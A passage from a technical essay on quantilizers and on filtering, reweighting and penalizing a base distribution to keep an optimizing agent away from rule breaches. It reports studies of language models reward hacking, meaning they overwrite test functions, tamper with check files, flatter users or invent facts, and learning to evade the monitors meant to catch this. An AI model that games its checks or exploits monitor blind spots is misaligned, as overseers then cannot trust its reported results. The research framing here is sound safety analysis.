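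Filtering the base also allows stronger selection. If each borderline act causes a loss of 0.25 and scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the earlier formula gives a best q of 0.16 and a guaranteed result of 0.84 for the unfiltered base. For the filtered base, the best q is about 0.05 and the guaranteed result is about 0.95, provided the remaining acts have roughly the same spread of scores.

At q = 1%, though, the acts the filter misses could still make up half of the acts the quantilizer samples, so selection this strong requires a very good detector.

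### When the bound falls and the harm rises

Filtering lowers the cost bound whenever the acts it removes have a higher average hidden cost than the base. In the courier example, the three borderline acts average 1.83, compared with 1.55 for all ten acts. If a perfect detector removes them, r is 0.7 and the remaining acts average 1.43. The bound at q = 0.1 falls from 15.5 to 14.3.

Filtering increases the actual harm. Before filtering, the quantilizer chose the bus lane, which has a hidden cost of 4, half of the time. With the bus lane gone, it sometimes reorders the stops, but it also drives across the crowded square on 14.3% of rounds, up from 10%. Its average hidden cost rises from 12.0 to 14.3, exactly the new bound. The detector worked perfectly, but removing the borderline acts spread their probability over the remaining acts, including a far worse one.

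A detector that also recognized the square would remove all of the harm. So a designer should filter out severe acts first, even when they are so rare that the borderline ones look like the bigger problem.

Mistaken flags can also make the results worse, depending on which clean acts they remove. Leaving a whole building's parcels at the front desk is harmless in the example, but a cautious detector might flag it as cutting corners. If the filter removes it along with the borderline acts, the average score falls from 23.4 to 20.7 and the courier crosses the square on 15% of rounds.

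### Filtering first, rejecting later or ranking last

A designer can apply a detector for borderline acts at three different points, and the cap depends on which one. Suppose the detector is perfect, 5% of acts in the base distribution are borderline, and the score puts all of them in the top tenth. With q = 10%, half of the acts the quantilizer keeps are borderline before any filtering.

- *Filter before selecting.* The detector removes 5% of the base, and the quantilizer keeps the top tenth of the remaining 95%. The cap is 1/(0.95 × 0.1), or 10.5.
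- *Reject after selecting.* The quantilizer picks from the top tenth of the original base and tries again whenever the detector flags its pick. All of its choices now come from the clean half of the top tenth, which is 5% of the base, so the cap is 20.
- *Rank flagged acts last.* Flagged acts stay in the base but go to the bottom of the ranking. The quantilizer fills its tenth with the best clean acts, and the cap stays at 10.

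None of the three ever takes a borderline act. Applied to the courier, where 30% of the base is borderline, they differ more:

| Use of the detector at q = 0.1 | Cap with 5% borderline | Courier's rounds across the square | Courier's average hidden cost | Courier's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10% | 12.0 | 23.6 |
| Filter before selecting | 10.5 | 14.3% | 14.3 | 23.4 |
| Reject after selecting | 20 | 20% | 20.0 | 25.2 |
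| Rank flagged acts last | 10 | 10% | 10.0 | 22.1 |

Rejecting afterwards gets the best score because it is in effect a quantilizer with q = 0.05. This could easily mislead a designer who compares the methods by performance. The larger the share of flagged acts at the top of the ranking, the harder the method selects among the rest. If nine tenths of the top tenth were borderline, the cap would be 100, and if all of it were, the quantilizer would have no acts left to choose from.

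Ranking flagged acts last is the safest of the three and is equivalent to filtering first and then using q/r instead of q. So a designer who has already filtered can undo the rise in the cap by selecting a little less strongly. By Taylor's optimality argument, no other procedure that avoids flagged acts and keeps the original cap gets a higher average score. This works as long as clean acts make up at least a fraction q of the base. Otherwise the top fraction q includes some flagged acts.

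The same choice arises in best-of-N sampling, where designers can easily make it by accident. If a system draws ten answers, discards the flagged ones and returns the best of the rest, the usual cap of 10 still holds. If it keeps drawing until it has ten unflagged answers, the cap is 10/r. If it draws a new batch whenever the best answer is flagged, the cap is 10 divided by the chance that the best answer is unflagged. When the borderline acts, 5% of the total, are spread evenly through the top tenth, that chance is 67% and the cap is 14.8.

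### Why the misses are not random

The ceiling of 5.3% assumed that every missed borderline act ends up in the top tenth, and there is reason to expect something close to this worst case. The quantilizer only takes acts that pass the detector and score well, so the result depends on how the detector performs on high-scoring acts, and the average catch rate is a poor guide to that.

Suppose 5% of expense claims are padded. Crudely padded claims make up 4% of all claims. The detector always catches them, and they also score badly because they get refused. Plausibly padded claims make up the other 1%. They pay well, and the detector catches half of them. The overall catch rate is 90%, as before. Without the filter, 10% of the top-scoring tenth of claims would be padded, all of them plausibly. With the filter, which again wrongly removes 2% of clean claims, the figure is 5.3%. The detector catches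 90% of all padded claims but only about half of those that selection would have picked.

Real detectors can be much worse than 90%. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built three tasks in which a small language model could earn reward by cheating. It could replace the function that tested its program in a coding task, agree with a patient's wrong guess in a medical task, or invent facts in a biography task. Larger language models judged the answers, given a description of the task and a general account of cheating but not the particular loophole. The table applies the judges' measured error rates to a base with 5% borderline acts.

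| Task and judge | Cheating caught | Clean answers flagged | Borderline rate left | Ceiling at q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 7% |
| Coding, Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 18% |
| Medical, Qwen3 235B | 14% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 45% |
| Biography, Qwen3 235B | 29% | 25% | 4.7% | 47% |

The biography figures are rough because they come from only 93 answers. Still, replacing a test function leaves a visible trace in the code, while flattery and made-up details look much like ordinary good service. Most human rule-skirting is probably closer to these. A judge given an explicit description of the breach would presumably do better than the judges here.

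Wong and colleagues also tested whether real monitors' misses are worse than random ones. They trained the small model by reinforcement learning on the coding task and subtracted reward whenever a monitor flagged an answer. Some monitors were real: language-model judges, and probes that read the model's internal activations. Others were artificial, made by randomly flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Unlike random mistakes, a real monitor's mistakes have a pattern that a learner can find.

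Among cheating answers, the share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with the judge, and the judge was slightly more likely to miss the cheating in these answers. The correlations are tiny (about −0.03), so tricks like this explain only a little of the judge's failure.

In the biography task, a probe caught 68% of the cheating in the data the researchers used to set its threshold, but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged during training.

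Wong and colleagues distinguish "semantic evasion", in which a model exploits mistakes that the monitor made from the start, from "representation evasion", in which training shifts the model's internal activations until the probe no longer responds. Only semantic evasion is possible with a quantilizer, because it samples from a fixed base distribution. But semantic evasion came first in every run with a probe penalty, and it was enough to make cheating dominant by the time representation evasion appeared.

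Adding a second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two independent detectors with the error rates of the worked example would leave a borderline rate of 0.05% and a ceiling of 0.5% at q = 10%. Wong and colleagues' results make independence doubtful. When training lowered one judge's accuracy by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. They mention that weak judges or poor instructions might explain this.

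### Screening out every true exploit

Even a detector that makes no mistakes can fail if it targets the wrong thing. In a further experiment on the coding task, Wong and colleagues used the true labels to screen every successful exploit out of the reward signal. Cheating still emerged in four of ten runs, compared with all ten without any intervention.

The definition of an exploit explains this result. An answer counted as an exploit only if the model replaced the test function, passed its own tests, and had not solved the problem. The training data therefore still included answers in which the model replaced the tests but failed its own version, and answers in which it replaced the tests and also solved the problem. These two kinds came to make up most of the answers that survived screening, so the model kept learning to replace the tests. On problems it couldn't solve, this habit produced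 exploits. Screening gave exploits neither a reward nor a penalty, so the model didn't learn to avoid them.

Filtering a fixed base distribution is different, because a removed act can't return. If a designer deletes every true exploit from a list of recorded acts and a quantilizer samples from that list, the probability of a true exploit is zero at any q. The attempted exploits left in the list may become more common, by a factor of at most 1/(rq), but sampling doesn't change them into other acts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces new answers after every update and generalizes from the ones it was rewarded for, so the deleted behavior can return through similar behavior that was rewarded.

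The difference shrinks if the base distribution is a trained model, because a model that imitates filtered records also generalizes from them. For example, if a designer deletes only the rolling stops that led to a near miss, the records still contain all the rolling stops that happened to go well, and a model trained on them will keep rolling through junctions. The filter has to remove every act of that kind, regardless of how it turned out.

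Wong and colleagues recommend screening with a very sensitive monitor that catches attempts to cheat as well as successes. In the medical task, their probe caught 75% of cheating answers and wrongly flagged 48% of clean ones. Screening with this probe, combined with easier questions, cut cheating by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by about one point. In the biography task, the same approach reduced cheating by only nine points, and screening did slightly worse than a penalty.

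A detector like that would weaken a quantilizer's limit on harm more. With 5% borderline acts, only 51% of the base distribution would pass the filter, which would nearly double the cap on every other harm, and 2.5% of what remained would still be borderline. Using q/r, here about twice the original q, would again restore the original cap.

### Training data where filtering worked

The best evidence for filtering comes from an experiment that removed cheating before a model had learned it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which the model must make a target number from a given set of numbers. The model writes its answer in one program file, and a second file checks it. The model can either solve the puzzle or edit the files so that the check always passes.

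They first had a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, produce about 16,000 worked examples, and followed the usual practice of keeping only those that passed the check, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of these were cheats, since o4-mini had sometimes tampered with the files when it couldn't find a solution. Filtering by score made the cheating problem worse, because it threw out failed solutions and kept every cheat that worked.

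Without these examples, two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the check. The researchers then trained the other six on the filtered examples and put them through the same reinforcement learning. Fewer than 200 bad examples led two of those six, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, to cheat in over 96% of their final answers.

When the researchers removed all the cheats and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, although the loophole was still there and still rewarded. The model also solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any method they tried. Instructions not to tamper with the tests had also suppressed cheating, but a strict version reduced honest solutions to zero and a milder one left them near 40%. Penalties for detected cheating worked better, but they require a detector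 throughout training, while the filter requires an exact check only once.

This looks like the opposite of the screening result, which may be because the two filters left different examples behind. Khalifa and colleagues had already dropped every example that failed the check, including failed attempts at cheating. The second filter left only examples with a correct solution, and few of those are likely to have involved tampering, since o4-mini had cheated when it was stuck. They tested the clean data only on this one model. The effect of contamination also varied between models, and Llama3.1-8B hardly ever cheated even after training on the contaminated examples.

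Partial filtering helped less consistently. In a second set of runs, Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Each model was slowest to start cheating when trained at the 5% rate. In one model, cheating leveled off at about 19% at that rate, compared with 45–52% at the higher rates. But a Llama model with 3 billion parameters ended near 80% at all three rates, so cutting the share of cheats from 20% to 5% only delayed its cheating.

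Larger experiments have removed whole subjects from a model's initial training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out dual-use biology, knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. General ability was unaffected, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens of text, meant to restore the knowledge. *DETER* (2026) cites later work by Rathi and Radford, which found that filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents better balances removing unwanted knowledge against keeping the rest. The advantage grows with scale, and the method tolerates errors in the labels given enough computing power for training.

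Token filtering keeps r higher than document filtering does. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explains that unwanted tokens often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so filtering whole documents discards too much good text. The equivalent for human records would be to cut the ten seconds of a badly handled junction from an hour of a driver's log and keep the rest.

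It is less clear how much of this applies to rule-skirting. A model can't easily work out how to grow a pathogen if its training data doesn't cover it, but a model of ordinary driving already has the knowledge needed to roll through a stop sign. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the general point formally. A model trained only on safe data has no information from the excluded sample, but the safe data may still support the harmful task, and the proof places no limit on how quickly the model could learn it later. A filter can stop a model from habitually committing a common breach while leaving it able to do so. The arithmetic game is the closer comparison, because the models there could also cheat and the filter affected only whether they did.

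A careful designer would filter both the training data and the finished model's outputs. Filtering the data may not be enough because, as Cohen and colleagues warn, an imitator may still give some probability to acts missing from its data. Filtering the outputs at the moment of choice sets the probability of any act the filter recognizes to zero.

When a filter keeps only a small share r of the base, any harmful acts that pass it can become much more common. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) measured how much of a large web crawl survives the standard filters that developers use to improve training text. The shares were 50.4%, 45.3%, 28.2%, 13% and, for the strictest, 2.1%. Anything harmful that passes the strictest filter could be up to 48 times as common in the remaining text as it was in the crawl. This doesn't break any quantilizer's guarantee, because a raw web crawl isn't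 a trusted base of human conduct. But if a designer filtered a trusted base that heavily, a quantilizer with q = 10% could make a harmful act up to 476 times as likely as it was in the unfiltered base.

### Traits that survive a filter

Some experiments have removed every visible instance of a behavior from the training data and found the behavior in the trained model anyway. In the LessWrong post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout gave a language model coding problems with instructions that encouraged it to game the tests. They drew ten answers per problem, picked honest ones, filtered out any remaining cheats, and trained models on the result without the encouraging instructions. The training set had only 146 examples, and cheating increased after training.

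Commenters suspected that some cheats had slipped through. The researchers replied that they had checked many of the examples by hand, had removed two or three cheats that their automatic judge had missed, and had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. The likelier source of the effect is the reasoning before each answer, which the filter did not check but the training also rewarded. About half of the reasoning traces contained a mention of a test case, 32% a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% a remark that one of the tests was wrong.

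The effect depended on how often a model cheated before training. Training on the same examples made GPT-4o cheat more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheat less. All of these models still cheated more than they did after ordinary training. If that pattern holds more widely, it is fairly encouraging for filtering human conduct, since common breaches start at high rates. The experiment was small, and nobody has tried it on records of people.

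A stranger route is "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. In the standard set-up, a teacher model told to love cats writes lists of three-digit numbers. Researchers discard any list that contains anything else and train a student model on the rest. The student sometimes comes to prefer cats too.

Dangerous habits can also survive filtering. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained students on the records of a teacher that favored destructive actions, after a keyword filter had removed those actions. The study then added a language model that checked each record's meaning, which removed one record out of 1,200. Average transfer was 41.8% with the extra filter and 35.5% without it. That gap is probably noise, because deleting the single record moved one student from 8.8% to 27.8%. When the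 teacher was destructive only after a trigger phrase, the habit did not transfer to its students.

Subliminal learning may be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace it to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning shortcut that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. With a medium-sized additional set, a student that chose wolves 8.9% of the time before training did so 50.4% of the time afterwards. When the researchers removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training, it chose wolves 12.9% of the time. The effect also faded if the additional set was too small or too large. It vanished when they trained all the weights, and Llama 3.1 didn't show it.

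This channel matters little for a quantilizer built on recordings of people, because the hidden signal comes from patterns specific to a teacher model's writing. It would matter if the designer supplemented sparse human records with model-generated examples.

It is hard to measure what gets through a filter. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) screened a student's text for a target animal, then had a larger model judge samples of the text that passed, from both trained students and control runs. The screen reduced references to the animal to roughly the controls' level, though the small remaining difference was still statistically distinguishable from zero. A simple text search was unreliable because "cat" also occurs in "category" and "scatter". Comparing the filtered base with an independent clean sample tells a designer more than counting what the filter removed.

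Asking the trained model is a poor substitute for testing its behavior. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, added text instead of removing it. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They hoped the model would then learn to cheat without becoming worse in other respects. The model endorsed the documents' view of cheating under questioning and even in debate. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on tests of broader misconduct such as blackmail and framing a colleague, while models that learned to cheat without reading the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

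## Can reweighting move sampled acts further from a prohibition?

Reweighting makes some acts in the base distribution more common and others rarer, for example by counting each record from a careful driver twice. Unlike filtering, it deletes none of them. Giving more weight to acts that stay well clear of a rule moves a quantilizer's choices away from it, but the effect fades as selection gets stronger. A designer who can measure an act's distance from the rule can often do better by including that distance in the ranking.

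### What reweighting does to the cost bound

Let w(a) be the weight of act a, scaled so that the weights average 1 over the base distribution. The new frequencies w(a)·D(a) then add up to one. A quantilizer makes each act at most 1/q times as likely as it is in the reweighted base, so

Q(a) ≤ w(a)·D(a) / q

If W is the largest weight, the right side is at most (W/q)·D(a). Multiplying by the hidden cost and adding up over all acts, as in the original proof, gives

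Σ Q(a)·C(a) ≤ (W/q) · Σ D(a)·C(a)

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most W/q times the original average. Filtering is the special case in which deleted acts get a weight of 0 and the others 1/r, where r is the share that remains.

Since the weights average 1, W can't be less than 1, so reweighting never improves this guarantee. It can still reduce the actual harm by making harmful acts rarer.

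### Six ways to handle one line

Suppose every act in the base distribution is legal, and the margins are spread evenly from 0 (at the line) to 1. The score is 1 minus the margin, so an act scores higher the closer it comes to the line, as when a driver saves time by staying just under the speed limit. The table compares six methods, all using q = 1% except the last.

| Method | Average margin | Chance of landing within 0.05 of the line | Guaranteed cap | Largest actual increase | Score given up |
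|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantilizing | 0.005 | 100% | 100 | 100 | none |
| Remove margins below 0.1 | 0.105 | 0% | 111 | 111 | 0.10 |
| Weights proportional to the margin | 0.067 | 25% | 200 | 20 | 0.06 |
| Weights proportional to its cube | 0.25 | 0.06% | 400 | 13 | 0.25 |
| Rank by closeness to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% | 100 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Raise q to 50% | 0.25 | 10% | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |

Plain quantilizing keeps the hundredth of the base nearest the line, where margins run from 0 to 0.01. Removing every act with a margin below 0.1 leaves nine tenths of the base, and the hundredth of that nearest the line has margins from 0.1 to 0.109.

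If acts are weighted in proportion to their margin, an act with margin m gets a weight of 2m, because the margins average 0.5. The share of the reweighted base with a margin below m is then m², so the top 1% ends at a margin of 0.1. A quarter of that 1% has a margin below 0.05, because 0.05² is a quarter of 0.1². If acts are weighted in proportion to the cube of their margin instead, the weight is 4m³ and the share below m is m⁴, so the top 1% extends to a margin of 0.32.

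For these two methods, the guaranteed cap is far above the largest actual increase. With weights of 2m, the largest weight is 2, so the cap is 2/0.01 = 200. But that weight belongs to acts with a margin of 1, which have the worst scores, so the quantilizer never takes them. Among the acts it takes, the one at margin 0.1 has the largest increase, becoming 0.2/0.01 = 20 times as likely. An act would become 200 times as likely only if the score increased with distance from the line. The cap holds for any score, but a designer who knows the score can calculate the actual increase and use it in the cost bound instead.

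The gap matters when the harm is close to the line. Suppose each act within 0.05 of the line does a hidden harm of 1 and the others do none, so the base distribution averages 0.05. The guaranteed bound on harm rises from 5 for plain quantilizing to 10 for the first set of weights and 20 for the second, while the actual harm falls from 1 to 0.25 to 0.0006.

The score here is 1 minus the margin, so any gain in average margin lowers the average score by the same amount. The three methods with an average margin of 0.25 therefore lose the same amount of score, but they protect against different things. Raising q leaves one act in ten close to the line but can at most double any unforeseen harm. Ranking by closeness to 0.25 leaves no acts close to the line but can make an unforeseen harm 100 times as likely.

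A designer can combine the two. Ranking acts by how close their margin is to 0.25, with q = 40%, keeps only those between 0.05 and 0.45 from the line. The average score is the same, and the cap is 2.5.

Of these methods, reweighting is the least robust to stronger selection, because it only makes acts near the line rare. At q = 0.01%, the average margin falls to 0.007 with the first set of weights and to 0.08 with the second. It is still 0.1 with the buffer and 0.25 with the changed ranking.

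### Why a cut needs a buffer

A filter that cuts exactly at the line would change nothing in this example, since every act is already legal, and the quantilizer would still pick acts that are almost breaches. Placing the cut short of the line moves the sampled acts back by about the same distance. If a designer scores a car on speed and deletes every record above the limit of 30 miles an hour, the car drives at just under 30, and moving the cut to 28 lowers that to just under 28.

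The extra distance matters most when the measured margins contain errors. Suppose the true margins run from −0.1 to 1, so that some acts break the rule, and the score keeps rising as acts go further past the line. Each measurement is off by 0.05, too high half the time and too low the other half. A filter that removes every act with a measured margin below zero removes three quarters of the breaches. But the highest-scoring acts left are breaches whose margins were measured too high, and at q = 1% every act the quantilizer takes breaks the rule, by between 0.03 and 0.05. If the filter instead removes acts with measured margins below 0.1, the true margins of the sampled acts are between 0.05 and 0.07. The buffer has to be at least as wide as the largest likely error.

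A designer who can't measure the margin might instead discard the highest scores, on the theory that the score is least trustworthy there. In the courier example, dropping the top 1% removes the drive across the crowded square. With the cap still at 10, sampling from the next 10% lowers the average hidden cost from 12.0 to 2.2 and the average score only from 23.6 to 22.6.

This works because the worst act happened to have the highest score, but the designer can't determine from the data how much to discard. It also raises the share of borderline acts from 50% to 60% of choices.

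### Rules that nobody encoded

All of these methods except discarding top scores and raising q need a measurable margin, so someone must first have written the rule down. They are not designed to protect other rules, and they can make breaches of those rules more likely.

Suppose each act also has a second margin, for a rule the designer never thought of. This margin is independent of the first and also spread evenly from 0 to 1. Approaching either line raises the score by the same amount, and q is again 1%. With plain quantilizing, sampled acts are on average 0.047 from the second line. Adding a buffer of 0.1 at the first line only lowers this average to 0.045.

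A penalty in the ranking does more harm. Subtracting 0.0625/(first margin) from the score makes 0.25 the best first margin. The average distance from the second line then falls to 0.024, and the share of acts within 0.05 of it rises from 58% to 93%. Once getting close to the first line no longer raises the score, the quantilizer can raise it only by getting close to the second.

Weights proportional to the first margin also raise the average distance from the second line slightly, to 0.078. This is a side effect of weaker selection, because acts near the first line are now rare and the quantilizer has to fill its 1% from a wider part of the original base. Raising q to 50% has a much larger effect, with an average distance of 0.33 from both lines.

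### A penalty in the ranking, tested on robots

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested a penalty of this kind with explicit safety rules. A simulated robot arm had to complete 60 tasks, such as placing objects, while following rules about how to grasp things and avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands. At each step, the robot's control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A separate simulation, the verifier, predicted the result of each sequence and scored it separately for safety and progress. The robot carried out the sequence with the highest average of the two scores.

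With an accurate verifier, choosing among 75 proposals instead of taking the first one cut the share of runs with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5% and raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8%. The researchers then introduced errors into the verifier. One version misjudged the positions of objects by about 10 centimeters, and two others simulated an arm that responded too strongly or too weakly. Averaged over these versions, violations fell only to 9.1%, and safe completion rose only to 47.0%.

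Violations became more common with more proposals in some groups of tasks. When the verifier simulated an arm that responded too strongly, violations in the hardest tasks around human hands rose from 10% at N = 30 to 18% at N = 75. The researchers chose such cases because they showed the effect clearly, and each figure comes from only 50 runs.

An unsafe movement can win if the verifier fails to predict the violation, or if it predicts the violation but gives the movement a progress score high enough to outweigh the penalty. The second case depends on the size of the penalty. By the paper's formula, one predicted violation lowers the safety score by 0.2, though the accompanying text gives the reduction as 1. If the formula is right, a gain of 0.2 in the progress score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is enough to offset a predicted violation.

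To stop progress from outweighing a predicted violation, Khattar and colleagues also tried removing every proposal with one before choosing the proposal with the most progress. When the verifier misjudged positions, this method chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with five proposals and in 161 with 75. A larger pool is more likely to contain a movement that looks safe, scores well and breaks a rule. Part of the rise may come from excluding from the count decisions in which no proposal looked safe, since there should be fewer of those with 75 proposals.

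One of two remedies tried at N = 75 was to choose at random among the proposals while favoring high scores, like the softened best-of-N that Khalaf and colleagues used for language models. At the best setting for each kind of arm error, violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2% and from 9.5% to 7.2%, and safe completion rose by more than four points. The gains were smaller when the verifier misjudged positions, and no single setting was best in every case.

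The other remedy was to reweight the safety and progress scores against each other, using a sample of decisions whose accurate scores the researchers knew. In the hard tasks around human hands, this raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50 and reduced runs with violations from six to two, compared with softened selection on the original weights. Across all 57 tasks held out of the fitting, safe completion barely changed for the arm that responded too strongly, and both safe completion and violations got worse for the arm that responded too weakly.

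The rules are explicit in this system, but the verifier counts violations and doesn't measure distance, so a movement that clears a hand by a millimeter gets the same safety score as one that clears it by half a meter. The cutoff is exactly where a violation begins, even though position errors are around 10 centimeters. Requiring a predicted clearance of 10 or 20 centimeters would be a natural next step, but neither remedy includes it.

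### Weighting the records of better people

The other practical methods measure how good an act is or how close the agent stays to its base distribution, and they contain no rules.

One common approach is to give more weight to records of skilled people. Designers often have a few records from experts and many from everyone else. Li, Xu and colleagues found in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection* that if a model imitates both sets together, part of its shortfall relative to the experts remains however much data it gets. In the worst case, this remaining shortfall is proportional to the share of non-expert records and to the performance gap between the two groups.

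To correct this, they weight each act by the ratio of its frequency among experts to its frequency in the combined records, and drop acts whose weight is below a threshold. They estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell expert records from combined ones. With enough data, the weighted records look as though only experts had produced them. The method did better than earlier ones in simulated robot movement, Atari games and image classification.

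By the reweighting bound, if a share η of the combined records comes from experts, no act can be more than 1/η times as common among experts as in the combined records. With η = 10% and q = 10%, a quantilizer whose base is expert conduct can make an act at most 100 times as likely as it is in the combined records, and at most 10 times as likely as it is among experts. If the designer trusts the experts, the cap of 10 is the useful one.

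But experts skirt rules too. Suppose 60% of expert drivers fail to stop fully at an empty junction (an invented figure), compared with 86% of ordinary drivers. If 10% of the records come from experts, the combined rate is 83%, and weights that perfectly recover the expert distribution lower it to 60%. A quantilizer with any q up to 60% could still fail to stop fully every time.

The classifier also has to generalize across situations and acts. Li and colleagues prove that if it treats each combination of situation and act as unrelated to the others, a good act that appears only in the ordinary records gets a weight of zero. The model then learns no more than it would from the expert records alone.

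Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, object that resemblance to experts is too narrow a test, because experts rarely get into trouble and their records hardly show how to get out of it. They credit an act if it leads to a situation experts have been in, even if no expert ever took that act. They train a classifier to recognize expert situations, trace back the acts that led there, and imitate those acts along with the expert records. This method did best on 20 of 21 benchmarks, typically by a factor of two to five.

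For rule-skirting, judging acts by where they lead could be worse than judging them by how closely they resemble expert acts. A driver who rolls through a stop sign ends up on the far side of the junction, where a careful driver ends up a few seconds later. The breach gets credit because it leads to a situation that experts also reach.

Yue and colleagues also describe an older method by Sasaki and Yamashina, which uses the outputs of previously trained imitators as weights. It works only if most of the records come from experts; otherwise, it steers the model toward the poorer conduct. If most people break a rule, these weights would make breaking it even more common.

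### Penalizing distance from the base

Developers can also leave the base distribution as it is and penalize the agent for departing from it. They usually measure the departure by KL divergence. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead:

χ²(Q‖D) = Σ Q(a) · (Q(a)/D(a) − 1)

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, while χ² averages the ratio itself, so it penalizes large ratios much more heavily. For a 0.1-quantilizer the ratio is always 10, which gives a χ² of 9. An agent limited to that χ² could take a one-in-a-million act about 0.3% of the time, compared with 20% under the matching KL limit and 0.001% for the quantilizer.

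Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the score is correlated with the true reward across the acts of the base, with a correlation of r. If the agent takes no act that the base never takes, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in score − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

where both gains are relative to the base and in standard deviations. A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

The theorem also gives a way to choose q. If scores are spread evenly, a quantilizer's gain in score is √3·(1 − q) standard deviations, and its χ² is 1/q − 1. The guaranteed gain is positive only if r² is greater than 1 − 3q(1 − q), so the correlation must be above 0.5 at q = 50%, 0.85 at q = 10% and 0.985 at q = 1%. If the correlation is 0.5 or less, no q guarantees an improvement over imitation.

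Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare how often the agent and the base policy each end up in a given situation and act in a given way there. Language-model developers usually compare the two policies' choices in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, an agent gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step because the score counted the cost of insulin. Its choices stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

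They tested the penalties in five environments, four of which appear here. The figures are true rewards, so higher is better, and each penalty is shown at the strength that worked best.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
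| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The KL and χ² penalties both prevented the collapse seen without a penalty, and both improved on the base. The difference between them is small. For the language model it is 0.13, while the KL results varied by 0.27 between runs. In the pandemic simulation, a variant of the KL penalty that compared situations but not acts reached −10.24, better than either χ² version.

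The way they chose the strengths also favors the method. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that in practice the designer can't pick the setting with the best true reward, because they don't know the true reward.

These penalties target acts that are rare in the base distribution. In the traffic simulation, the agent was scored on average speed, and without a penalty its cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the penalty for doing so is large.

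A penalty on distance from the base distribution does almost nothing to discourage breaches that people commit every day. If 86% of drivers fail to stop at an empty junction, an agent that never stops has a χ² divergence of only 0.16 from that base. Raising the probability of an act from one in 10,000 to one in 100 gives a χ² about six times as large.

### Planning for the worst true reward

Liu and colleagues start from the same assumption, but their agent maximizes its performance under the worst true reward that still has a correlation of r with the score. The solution is again a χ² penalty, with a correction for how much the agent's score has improved. For a quantilizer with evenly spread scores, q = 50% and r = 0.8, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.33 to 0.39 standard deviations. The correlation needed for any guaranteed gain does not change, so it is still 0.985 at q = 1%.

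In tests on the same five environments, their agents had similar true rewards to agents trained with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, and better worst-case returns. The weak point was behavior that the base never shows. The correlation places no limit on the harm such acts might do, so an agent planning for the worst should avoid them. But both methods use a classifier to estimate how unusual an act is, and the original version had trained its classifier too little to detect some unseen acts. With more classifier training, the agents took such acts much less often. In two environments, the classifier detected no unseen acts, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed them.

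They also excluded runs with unseen acts from the worst-case figures and separately reported how often those acts occurred. The worst-case figures are therefore too favorable to any agent that acts outside the base.

In a second version, the designer lists the features that might matter, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, and the agent prepares for the worst weighting of them. This also shows the designer which feature the agent is most likely to neglect. The method did best when the list was right, but here, too, it depends on someone writing down what matters. When the researchers judged the agents on features missing from the list, this version lost much of its advantage, while the version without a list hardly changed.

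### Penalizing unusual answers

For best-of-N sampling, a designer can apply the penalty to each answer. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower an answer's score according to how unusual the answer is. They train a small network to reproduce part of the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. The network does this badly on answers unlike those it has seen, so they use the size of its error to measure how unusual an answer is.

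They tested this with a three-billion-parameter language model on three sets of reasoning problems, drawing N answers per question, with N up to 512. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

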